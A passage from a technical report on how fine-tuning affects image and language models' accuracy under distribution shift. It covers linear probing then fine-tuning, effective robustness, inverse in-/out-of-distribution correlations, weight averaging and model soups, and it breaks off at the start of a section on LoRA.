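The team also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of each image. Living-17 is a set of photographs of 17 types of animal, and its shifted images show different species or breeds of the same types. On this dataset, features moved by an average of 0.0188 for target images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The theory predicts a larger movement for target images, and nine of ten comparisons agreed with it, the exception being full fine-tuning on satellite images. The 13% difference on Living-17 is small, so it is weak evidence that mismatched features account for the whole loss.

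### Early stopping, and cases where full fine-tuning wins

The loss does not appear to be ordinary overfitting to the target domain, because stopping training earlier recovers little of it. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate for full fine-tuning by accuracy on the shifted data, which a developer facing an unseen domain cannot do. Its average accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.3%. Training only the output layer, with its settings also chosen on shifted data, reached 67.1%. The only ranking this changed was on satellite images, where full fine-tuning moved ahead, 40.2% to 37.1%. In the two-dimensional example, the weight on x₂ climbs steadily from 0 to 0.62, so every earlier stopping point is worse.

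Full fine-tuning does better than training only the output layer when the shift is small. It scored 92.3%, compared with 82.7%, on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected in almost the same way as the target dataset, CIFAR-10. It also scored 1.8 points higher on ImageNetV2, a similar re-creation of ImageNet.

Full fine-tuning also does better than training only the output layer when the pretrained features are weak. In a repeat of the Living-17 test with an older pretrained model, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animals and training only the output layer scored 66%.

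Feature quality may also explain an apparent contradiction with later work. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Training only the output layer gave the lowest accuracy of their seven methods, 61%, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73%. Their model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of 14 million images, while Kumar and colleagues used CLIP for DomainNet. Kumar and colleagues had warned that ImageNet pretraining alone gives poor features for DomainNet, and that training only the output layer might not be the best method there.

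### Training the output layer first

In the theorem, distortion depends on where the output layer starts. The two-dimensional example shows how strongly the starting value of v affects the rule that full fine-tuning learns:

| Starting output weight | Learned rule |
|---|---|
| −1 | x₁ − 0.80x₂ |
| 0 | x₁ + 0.62x₂ |
| 1 | x₁ + 0.80x₂ |
| √2 | x₁ + x₂ |

All four rules fit the target data perfectly. Starting v at −1 reverses the sign of x₂'s coefficient, as does any start below about −0.71, because v then stays negative throughout training. Training the output layer first sets v to √2, which brings the target error to zero, so full fine-tuning then changes nothing.

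LP-FT applies this idea to real networks. In the experiments, it had the highest average accuracy on both target and shifted data. It was best on nine of the ten shifts, and on the tenth it was 0.9 points behind training only the output layer, which is within the margin of error. On Living-17, it moved the features roughly 20 times less than full fine-tuning. On five of the six target datasets, LP-FT at least matched full fine-tuning on the target and beat it on the shifted data, so full fine-tuning's losses on shifted data were avoidable in those cases, as weight averaging also showed for CLIP. On satellite images, LP-FT kept only part of the gain on the target, scoring 51.8% compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning.

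The mathematical support for LP-FT is much weaker than the support for the claim that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT avoids this distortion covers only perfect pretrained features. In that case, training the output layer alone is enough, and the second stage, fine-tuning the whole model, changes nothing. For imperfect features they have only experiments, and in some of these LP-FT still did slightly worse on shifted data than training the output layer alone. With CLIP's vision transformer on Living-17, LP-FT scored 86.1% on shifted data, compared with 87.6% for the output layer alone, although it scored higher on target data (98.0% compared with 97.5%).

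LP-FT may also work for a second reason. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) analyses the method with an approximation that treats a network as linear in small changes to its weights. During the first stage, the usual classification loss makes the output layer's weights much larger. Small changes in the features then produce large changes in the predictions, so the second stage can fit the data while changing the features less. The larger weights can also make the model's predicted probabilities less accurate. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, can correct this.

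### When the target task needs a new feature

LP-FT protects pretrained features best when they are nearly sufficient. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case where they are not. In its model, the correct answer is the sum of m + 1 features, and pretraining has found m of them. One spare unit, which starts with a tiny weight in a random direction, must learn the last feature.

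When the pretrained model is missing one feature, training the output layer before full fine-tuning (LP-FT) delays the distortion but does not prevent it. The correct output weight for each feature is 1, but the output layer learns larger weights because the other features can partly make up for the missing one. They can do this because their units' outputs are never negative and so have a positive average. With 20 orthogonal pretrained features, the best available output weights are 4 to 5% too large. Once full fine-tuning begins and the spare unit starts to learn, those weights have to come down, and the pretrained features change along with them.

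Boursier and Flammarion instead train the output layer much faster than the features throughout training. The output weights then readjust almost immediately whenever a feature changes. The spare unit also learns much faster than the pretrained ones, because its tiny weight is paired with a large output weight that amplifies its updates. They proved that in the limiting case the pretrained features stay fixed while the new one converges to the correct direction. The number of examples required grows with the number of input dimensions but not with m. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles to each other and that the number of input dimensions is much larger than m².

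In a simulation with 20 pretrained features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well at first. Its error on new target data then rose, and it ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Making the output layer learn much faster caused almost no distortion. Penalizing movement of the feature weights from their pretrained values also worked well, but these last two methods needed substantially more training.

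These results reverse the order that Kumar and colleagues found on Living-17:

| Method | Target data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.7% |
| Output layer trained 10 times faster | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on leaving the pretrained weights | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| LP-FT | 97.8% | 82.6% |

One possible reason is that Living-17 requires no important new feature, since its images come from the same collection used for pretraining. Another is that making the output layer learn 10 times faster is not enough. In the two-dimensional example, full fine-tuning from v = 0 gives x₂ a weight of 0.87 if the output layer learns 10 times faster and 0.98 if it learns 100 times faster.

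Boursier and Flammarion also measured different losses in their simulation. They tested the network on new data from the target task and measured distortion by how well its features still served the pretraining task. Their distortion score is therefore closer to a measure of forgetting than to a measure of accuracy on unseen domains.

The theory of Kumar and colleagues also leaves out the weights a network has before pretraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) found that the relative size of these initial weights in different layers affects fine-tuning. In a simplified network, small initial weights in the earlier layers allowed fine-tuning to both reuse and refine pretrained features, which reduced error on new tasks that needed only some of those features. The relative size of the initial weights also affected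 accuracy in standard image networks and transformers, but the study covers only the fine-tuning task, not shifted data.

### Starting from a trained output layer

If a random output layer were the only cause of the loss, a model that already had a trained one should be safe. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested models whose classifiers were already trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of eight ImageNet variants, such as sketches or cartoons, and each time measured the change in accuracy on the other seven.

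A vision transformer pretrained only on ImageNet gained an average of 1.3 points of accuracy on the other variants after full fine-tuning, 0.7 after training the output layer alone and 2.3 after LP-FT. But models first trained on much larger web collections lost a lot of robustness under full fine-tuning, even though they too began with a trained classifier. For the model pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, training only the output layer worked best. A random output layer therefore cannot be the only cause of this loss. These results do not refute the theory, because a classifier fitted to ordinary photographs may still be far from the best one for sketches.

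The clearest failure of LP-FT comes from the driving study *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, where the two-stage recipe backfired. The researchers took TransFuser, a driving model trained in a simulator, and trained it further to imitate human drivers on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 frames of real city footage. They then darkened or compressed the camera images and measured how far the model's planned path moved.

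After 1,000 frames of ordinary fine-tuning, the planned path moved 2.4 times as far in response to darkening as it had before, and 3.4 times as far in response to compression. With LP-FT, these responses were 1.96 and 1.60 times as large as with ordinary fine-tuning, or around five times their original levels. The increase over ordinary fine-tuning appeared in all four cities. Performance on the target improved with ordinary fine-tuning. By 20,000 frames, the average distance between the planned position and the human driver's, two seconds ahead, had fallen from 8.0 to 1.4 metres, but both responses were still above their original levels.

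The study did not meet the theorem's conditions, so this result does not contradict it. TransFuser already had a trained output layer and had learned its features from simulated images. Even before fine-tuning, it reacted 1.5 to 4.9 times as strongly to altered images as a version trained on real footage, which suggests its features suited real images poorly. But many developers also have little data and a model pretrained in a rather different setting, and for them LP-FT is not a safe default.

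The study also measured how far a model's path moves when the camera image is altered, which is different from accuracy on an unseen domain. A path that moves further when the image darkens may indicate a fragile model or one that relies more on its camera. In a second model, ReCogDrive, the researchers trained small components added to the language model, along with the output layer, and left the vision network fixed. After 20,000 frames, the model's responses to darkening and compression had fallen to 36% and 33% of their original levels. Part of this apparent gain in robustness came from the model relying less on its camera, because its response to a blank grey image had also fallen, to 47%.

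A road test in the same study shows that measuring these effects on recorded data can miss problems that appear on the road. A camera-based driving model called LTF had completed all five of its trips on a 143-metre route. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,667 local samples, its error on held-out recordings fell, and their checks on its sensitivity and use of the image found no problem. It then drifted out of its lane on each of its next two trips.

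## What experiments on image models show

The driving study shows that a model can improve on its target domain and behave worse elsewhere, but not how often this happens. To find out, several groups trained hundreds or thousands of models, mostly image classifiers, and compared each model's accuracy on its target domain with its accuracy on shifted data. The largest early studies found that the two accuracies usually rise together. Later work found cases where one rises as the other falls, and a reason the early studies could have missed them.

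### Accuracies that rise together

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. Each model was trained on one dataset, treated here as its target domain. They plotted each model's accuracy on new images from that dataset against its accuracy on a shifted dataset. In most cases, the points lay close to a rising line. R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

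| Target data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a re-creation | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
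| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more target data moved it along the line, not off it.

The line is straight only after a rescaling called the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2). Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose the inputs for two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ. In the shifted domain, the first centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, the second moves to the opposite point, and the spread of each cloud is multiplied by γ. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of Δ,

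probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(target accuracy).

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, so the random part of the shift hardly affects the classifier. If α/γ is 0.7, target accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to shifted accuracies of about 82%, 88% and 95%.

This model assumes there is no conflict like the one between the shadow and the marker in the earlier example. When a marker's meaning reverses, the data shift along a direction the classifier relies on, so the formula no longer applies.

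The linear trend also failed to hold in some of the experiments. R² was 0.44 for CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The most striking exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where models must detect whether a small patch contains tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

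### Effective robustness

Where a line does exist, it gives a baseline for judging a single model. *Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its target accuracy:

ρ(f) = A(f, U) − β(A(f, T)).

Here A(f, T) and A(f, U) are the model's accuracies on the target and unseen domains, and β is the fitted line. Suppose the odds of a correct answer on the unseen domain are typically half the odds on the target. A model with 80% accuracy on the target has odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy, on the unseen domain.

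| Invented example | Target accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Prediction from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway through fine-tuning | 80% | 72% | 66.7% | 5.3 points |
| End of fine-tuning | 90% | 82% | 81.8% | 0.2 points |

The model's effective robustness has almost vanished, although it is now more accurate in both domains.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pretrained image models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and measured target and shifted accuracy after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then faded, while both accuracies kept increasing. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage. The peak was higher for larger models and for models pretrained on larger, more varied datasets. At that peak,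 the models correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong, so they had learned something that ordinary training on the target does not provide.

The amount of effective robustness left after adaptation depended on the test set. One large model lost all of it on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. None of the several methods tested for preserving effective robustness kept it high when accuracy on the target domain was high.

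A fall in effective robustness is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a fall in accuracy outside the target domain. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet caused the latter. Effective robustness also doesn't measure how far a model is from the trade-off curve, because the line it uses as a baseline describes existing models, and a better method might beat all of them.

### Four patterns, and one that was missing

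A year later, a larger survey found that the rising line was only one possibility. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models on many datasets, varying the architecture and other choices, and plotted target accuracy against accuracy on shifted data. They saw four patterns:

- A rising line, which suggests a mild shift.
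- A vertical line, where models with the same target accuracy differ widely on shifted data. The target data do not determine which features a model should use, and some of those features fail elsewhere.
- A flat line near the bottom, where the shift is so severe that no model does well.
- No clear trend.

The researchers did not find that models with higher target accuracy did worse on other domains. They concluded that people who want a more robust model should focus on reducing its target error, and that large pretrained models run little risk of overfitting to the target.

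Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, dispute both conclusions. They found several datasets, starting with Camelyon17, where models that did better on the target data (in-distribution, or ID) tended to do worse on the shifted data (out-of-distribution, or OOD).

### Inverse correlations on Camelyon17

The creators of a standard version of Camelyon17 had trained ten copies of the image network DenseNet-121 that differed only in their random seed. Teney and colleagues froze the features of each copy and retrained its output layer with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 models.

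These models differed little in target accuracy, so the team also trained output layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to use different features. For each image and each output layer, the method computes how sensitive the top score is to every feature. The penalty is large when two output layers are sensitive to the same features and near zero when their sensitivities are unrelated. Training minimises

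classification loss + 10 × diversity penalty.

For nearly all of the ten networks, as the number of passes varied, ordinary models with higher accuracy on the training hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one, although the differences in accuracy on the training hospitals were small. The groups of 24 covered a wider range and made the pattern clearer. Both accuracies rose together up to a point, after which accuracy at the new hospital fell while accuracy on the training hospitals kept rising. The pattern was not equally clear for every network.

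Teney and colleagues then showed how an ordinary study would have missed this. They kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one chart. The falling lines disappeared, and the points formed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

An invented example shows how this can happen. As training continues, two networks both improve from 96% to 98% on the target. At the new hospital, the first falls from 85% to 81% and the second from 75% to 71%. Someone who keeps only the final versions sees two models with the same target accuracy and a ten-point difference at the new hospital, but can't see that each lost four points there while improving on the target.

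Selecting models by target accuracy has the same effect, because it discards models with slightly lower target accuracy but better results elsewhere. Teney and colleagues point to Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark whose creators tuned every method for target accuracy and then reported no correlation. All the methods scored 98 to 99% on the target, so their target accuracy varied too little to show one. The same criticism applies to any comparison of methods that chooses settings on the training domains, although a developer with no data from the new domain has few other ways to choose them.

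Teney and colleagues conclude that good performance on shifted data sometimes requires giving up target accuracy. Their evidence supports this for output layers trained this way on these frozen features, but it does not show that tumour detection itself requires the trade-off. They acknowledge that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge about the task, beat both the highest target accuracy and the highest shifted accuracy in their experiment. Their own models were therefore below the best achievable trade-off curve.

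### Five more datasets

The team repeated the experiment on five other datasets, with up to five well-known training methods and ten seeds each, and recorded both accuracies after every pass. They found some degree of inverse correlation between the two on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Relation between target and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts from different periods | Choose one of 172 subject categories | Clearly inverse |
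| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Clearly inverse |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Detect toxic comments | Inverse after fine-tuning, barely so when only the output layer was trained |
| Yearbook portraits from different periods | Classify as male or female | Mostly positive, slightly inverse among the most accurate models |
| Hospital records from different periods | Predict readmission | Mostly positive |

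Only two of the five datasets contain images. Waterbirds is artificial, and its shifted score, like CivilComments's, measures accuracy on the worst group rather than on an unseen domain. The yearbook portraits are the only natural images, and the conflict there was small. Teney and colleagues argue that the conflict still matters because it appears at the high accuracies that the best models reach.

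For each training run, the charts highlight the pass with the best target accuracy and the pass with the best shifted accuracy. The pass that is best on shifted data cannot beat the other on the target, so some gap between the two will nearly always appear, even if it comes from random fluctuation. The evidence is therefore the size of the gap and its consistency across runs.

### When an extra feature starts to hurt

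Teney and colleagues also proved that an inverse relation can arise in a simple linear model. In this model, adding a domain-specific feature always lowers the error on the target, but it raises the error on shifted data if the feature becomes unreliable enough there.

A small example shows how much "enough" is. Let

y = x₁ + noise with variance 1,
x₂ = y + noise with variance v,

where v is 0.25 in the target domain. A rule that uses x₁ alone has a mean squared error of 1 in every domain. The best rule for the target that uses both inputs is 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, and its error is 0.04 + 0.64v.

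| Domain | v | Error using x₁ alone | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Mild shift | 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Severe shift | 4 | 1.00 | 2.60 |

Under the mild shift, x₂ is four times as noisy as before but still helps, and the model with the lower target error also does better elsewhere. The relation turns negative only when v exceeds 1.5. Teney and colleagues informally suggest that the different patterns depend on the size of the shift in this way, with rising lines for mild shifts and falling lines for more severe ones. This would reconcile their results with those of Miller and colleagues, whose most regular lines came from re-created versions of the same dataset.

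### A large study that found no trade-off

Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025, after fine-tuning 231 models with seven methods. They used five datasets to test resistance to adversarial attacks and a sixth, DomainNet, to test accuracy on unseen domains. Each of DomainNet's six styles (photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick drawings) served in turn as the target. They tested each model at intervals throughout training.

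Accuracy on the other styles rose early in training and then levelled off, below accuracy on the target style. Both fell slightly late in training, which Li and colleagues attribute to ordinary overfitting. On Caltech256, a set of everyday object photographs, however, robustness to adversarial attacks reached about 25% after some 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to around 90%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attacks, but not between accuracy on the target style and accuracy on unseen styles.

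The team tested models throughout training, so the objection about keeping only final versions does not apply to their training curves. It does affect their comparison of methods, which uses each run's peak accuracy on the unseen styles. Peak accuracy does not show whether accuracy later declined, and a developer without data from those styles could not identify the peak.

The comparison between target styles is also hard to interpret. Models tuned on photographs averaged 64% on the other styles, and models tuned on quick drawings averaged 72%. The gap may come from the different test styles rather than from drawings teaching more robust features. Photographs are probably the easiest style for a network pretrained mostly on them, and they are among the test styles for models tuned on drawings but not for models tuned on photographs.

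### Why the studies disagree

The models' starting points explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues gave their model a new output layer with random weights, so at first it could do little better than guess in any style, and fine-tuning was almost certain to improve its accuracy in all of them. A zero-shot model such as CLIP can already label images before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can lower its accuracy. Li and colleagues also did not measure effective robustness, which may have fallen in their models while accuracy rose, as it did for Andreassen and colleagues.

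Kumar and colleagues and Li and colleagues ranked full fine-tuning and output-layer training in opposite orders on DomainNet. Both studies added a new output layer, so the starting point cannot explain the disagreement. The difference in pretraining noted earlier is a better explanation, and it fits the finding of Hwang and colleagues that models pretrained on huge web collections lost the most. A plausible reason is that broad pretraining produces features that already work across styles, so fine-tuning has more to damage. The two DomainNet experiments also differed in other ways, including the amount of training data, so pretraining may not be the whole explanation.

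The difference in tasks probably explains why these results disagree with those of Teney and colleagues. DomainNet's styles, like the domains in most of the DomainBed datasets, change how an object looks but not its label, so they probably don't force a trade-off between accuracy in one domain and accuracy in others. The backgrounds in Waterbirds, however, mislead a model in testing. None of these studies changed the task while keeping the pretrained model and the starting point the same, which would test this explanation directly.

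### Fine-tuning for robustness in pathology

The experiments above fine-tuned models to be accurate on a target, and any robustness was a by-product. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues made robustness the goal. They fine-tuned ten networks that turn images of tissue into features for other models to use. These features reflect the scanner and the chemical stain as well as the tissue. The fine-tuning aimed to make them insensitive to scanner and stain, and used no diagnostic labels.

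The team measured robustness with an index based on which images have similar features. It is high when an image's nearest neighbours share its tissue type and low when they merely come from the same medical centre. After fine-tuning, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every network improved. Before fine-tuning, the features of one network, Phikon-v2, grouped lymph-node images by medical centre and not at all by whether they contained cancer. Afterwards they grouped the images by whether they contained cancer and not by centre, even though none of the five centres had supplied data for the fine-tuning.

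Performance on medical tasks also improved. On 63 tasks that use whole slides, such as predicting mutations or survival, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten networks gained. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose for nine of the ten, from 0.398 to 0.411 on average. On a third benchmark, eight networks improved, one stayed the same and one got slightly worse. Results varied more on individual tasks. UNI2-h, one of the strongest networks, improved from 57.6 to 65.4 at predicting one breast-cancer mutation but fell from 66.6 to 63.8 at predicting HER2 status, which guides treatment.

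Filiot and colleagues suggest that differences between scanners and stains are mostly noise for these tasks, so removing them does no harm and makes the biological signal easier to use. If so, this is the case described earlier, in which discarding domain-specific features loses no information about the label.

The result does not show that adapting a model to one hospital is safe, because the fine-tuning did not target any one hospital. The robustness index is also indirect because, as the paper acknowledges, it does not measure whether a diagnostic model built on the features stays accurate at a new laboratory. The paper does not describe the fine-tuning in enough detail for others to repeat it, though the team has released two of the tuned networks.

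The training objective seems to matter. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning anatomix, a pretrained biomedical network, with an ordinary loss on the training domains. Whether the whole network or only its decoder was tuned, it did significantly worse under domain shift, on every dataset, than the paper's own method, which keeps the pretrained features frozen. The two approaches also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

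### Face recognition and forgotten skills

*Trade-offs in Cross-Domain Generalization of Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Biometric Applications* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2025) reports much larger losses, but most of them are of another kind. The study tested three versions of CLIP, each tuned for a different biometric task, on 14 general image datasets, including food, cars, flowers and traffic signs. One version recognises faces. Another detects morphed images, which blend two people's faces. The third detects attempts to fool a camera with a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask.

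| Version of CLIP (larger model) | Average without further training | Average with a new output layer for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Tuned for face recognition | 56.7% | 80.8% |
| Tuned to detect morphed faces | 69.3% | 84.9% |
| Tuned to detect camera spoofing | 69.4% | 84.9% |

The version tuned for face recognition lost 13 points on average, while the other two lost almost nothing. Chettaoui and colleagues link the difference to the difficulty of the task, since the face recogniser had to distinguish 200,000 people and the other two only had to choose between two answers. The amount of training data also differed, with 4 million images for face recognition and 40,000 for morph detection, so the study does not show which factor was responsible.

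Based on the last column, the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the features less than the 13-point loss implies. CLIP labels an image by comparing its features with those of a written description. The fine-tuning changed the image side of the model and left the text side alone, so the two no longer matched as well. With a new output layer, which does not use the text side, the loss was about 4 points.

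These losses count as forgetting in this report because CLIP could recognise food and flowers before tuning, though the paper calls them reduced "cross-domain generalization". Robustness would mean recognising faces in new collections of photographs. The tuned model did this better than the original CLIP on all seven face benchmarks, none of which supplied its training data. On IJB-C, one of the hardest, the share of genuine matches accepted rose from 44.7% to 93.4%, with false matches held to one in 10,000.

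The spoofing detector's results on the same question are mixed. Its developers trained it on three collections of spoofing attempts, and the test used a fourth. Tuning cut the smaller model's average error rate across real and fake faces from 44.0% to 15.6%, but raised the larger model's from 31.4% to 43.0%. The larger model therefore got worse on an unseen domain of the task it was tuned for, even though it had forgotten almost none of its old skills. This result also contradicts the paper's statement that each tuned version does best on its own task. One model on one test set is weak evidence, but it shows that a test of old skills can miss a failure in a new domain.

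### One shifted test set is not enough

Most of these studies judge robustness by one shifted test set for each target. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on one such set predicts success on another. They used language models, where one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, has many test sets. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from a single dataset and tested them on seven others.

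The table shows the largest model of each family after tuning on a dataset called SNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (target) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Which model looks more robust depends on the test dataset. OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS, where OPT performs no better than chance.

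A model's scores on two shifted test sets may rise together only because the model is getting better at the task. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning, fitted a curve that predicts each shifted score from the target score, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The remainder is effective robustness, but they fitted the baseline to versions of the same model instead of to many different models. They then checked whether the remainders for two test sets rose and fell together.

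The study found no general pattern. Some pairs of test sets had a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. Doing better than expected on one shifted test set therefore does little to predict whether a model will do so on another, and no single test set can represent unseen domains in general. The study covers only one language task and could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test data during pretraining.

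In *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), the ranking of more than 40 image classifiers changed with the type of shift and with its strength. The benchmark uses an image generator to produce 14 changes of style or weather, each at five strengths, such as the same scene in light snowfall and in deep snow. An automatic filter removed 88% of the generated images that no longer showed the right object, but it also discarded 12% of the good ones. A developer who compares models in light snow may therefore choose the wrong one for heavy snow.

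## Fine-tuning methods that lose less robustness

When pretraining has already made a model robust, the simplest way to keep it robust is to limit what fine-tuning changes. The methods below differ in what they hold fixed: the weights, the number of directions in which the weights can move, the training objective, or the model's features and outputs. Most of the evidence comes from testing CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet, which may not be strictly unseen domains for a model pretrained on web images.

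### Averaging with the pretrained model

The weight averaging that showed CLIP's earlier losses to be avoidable has two steps. Wortsman and colleagues, who call it WiSE-FT, first fine-tune the model as usual. They then average every weight with its pretrained value:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁,

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the usual size, so it costs no more to run. These are the results for a large version of CLIP, ViT-L:

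| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (α = 0) | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| Fully fine-tuned (α = 1) | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Half and half (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Tossing a coin for each image to decide which of the two models labels it would give the midpoint of their accuracies, 81.2% on ImageNet and about 71% under shift. Averaging the models' weights gives accuracy nearly 6 points higher on each measure, which is also higher than either original model's. The largest recovery was on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy there from 77.2% to 65.4%, and averaging raised it to 79.9%.

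### Why the average can beat both models

The explanation is clearest when only the output layer has changed. The model's scores are then its fixed features multiplied by the output weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the choice is between "lemon" and "orange" and that both images show lemons:

| Image | Zero-shot scores (lemon, orange) | Fine-tuned scores | Average |
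|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 6, 2 | 3, 4 | 4.5, 3 |
| Photograph | 3, 4 | 7, 2 | 5, 3 |

When two models each misclassify a different image, their average can still classify both correctly if each model is more confident on the image it gets right. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern of confidence in CLIP. The fine-tuned model had a larger gap between its top two scores than the zero-shot model on ImageNet, but a smaller one on shifted images. On most of the shifted sets, when the two models disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often than the fine-tuned model's.

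This explanation doesn't directly apply to a fully fine-tuned network, because the network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network no better than guessing. Averaging seems to work here because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and stays in a region where accuracy is high along the straight line between the two models. Nobody has explained why accuracy stays high along this line, or how error on the target relates to error on shifted data along it.

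Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models also keeps features closer to the zero-shot model's than averaging the two models' features does. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, compared features using a similarity score that is 1 when their arrangement is identical. Against the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model scored 0.40, the averaged features scored 0.67, and the weight-averaged model scored 0.83.

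### Learning rates

A developer could instead try to stay close to the pretrained model by using a lower learning rate. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, accuracy rose by 5 points on ImageNet and fell by 8 under distribution shift. Raising the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but lowered accuracy under shift by as much as 8, so a developer who measured only ImageNet accuracy could miss the loss.

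Changing the learning rate traded accuracy on the fine-tuning domain against accuracy on other domains, but averaging weights removed this trade-off, even at the higher rate. No other setting tested beat averaging, including the number of passes through the data and a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. The only method that matched it also keeps a running average of the weights throughout training.

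### Averaging several fine-tuned models

A *model soup* averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings. A uniform soup includes them all. A greedy soup adds them in order of validation accuracy and keeps each one only if the soup's accuracy rises.

Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Mixout*, use a formula from earlier work to explain the benefit. For M models whose weights are close together, the expected squared error of the average is approximately

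bias² + variance / M + covariance × (M − 1) / M.

The variance measures how much one model's prediction changes between training runs, and the covariance measures how much two models err together. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6, averaging five models lowers their combined contribution to the error from 1 to 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6. Averaging does not change the bias, so if every run learns to rely on a hospital's marker, the soup will rely on it too.

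### Low-rank updates

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction to it:

W = W₀ + AB,

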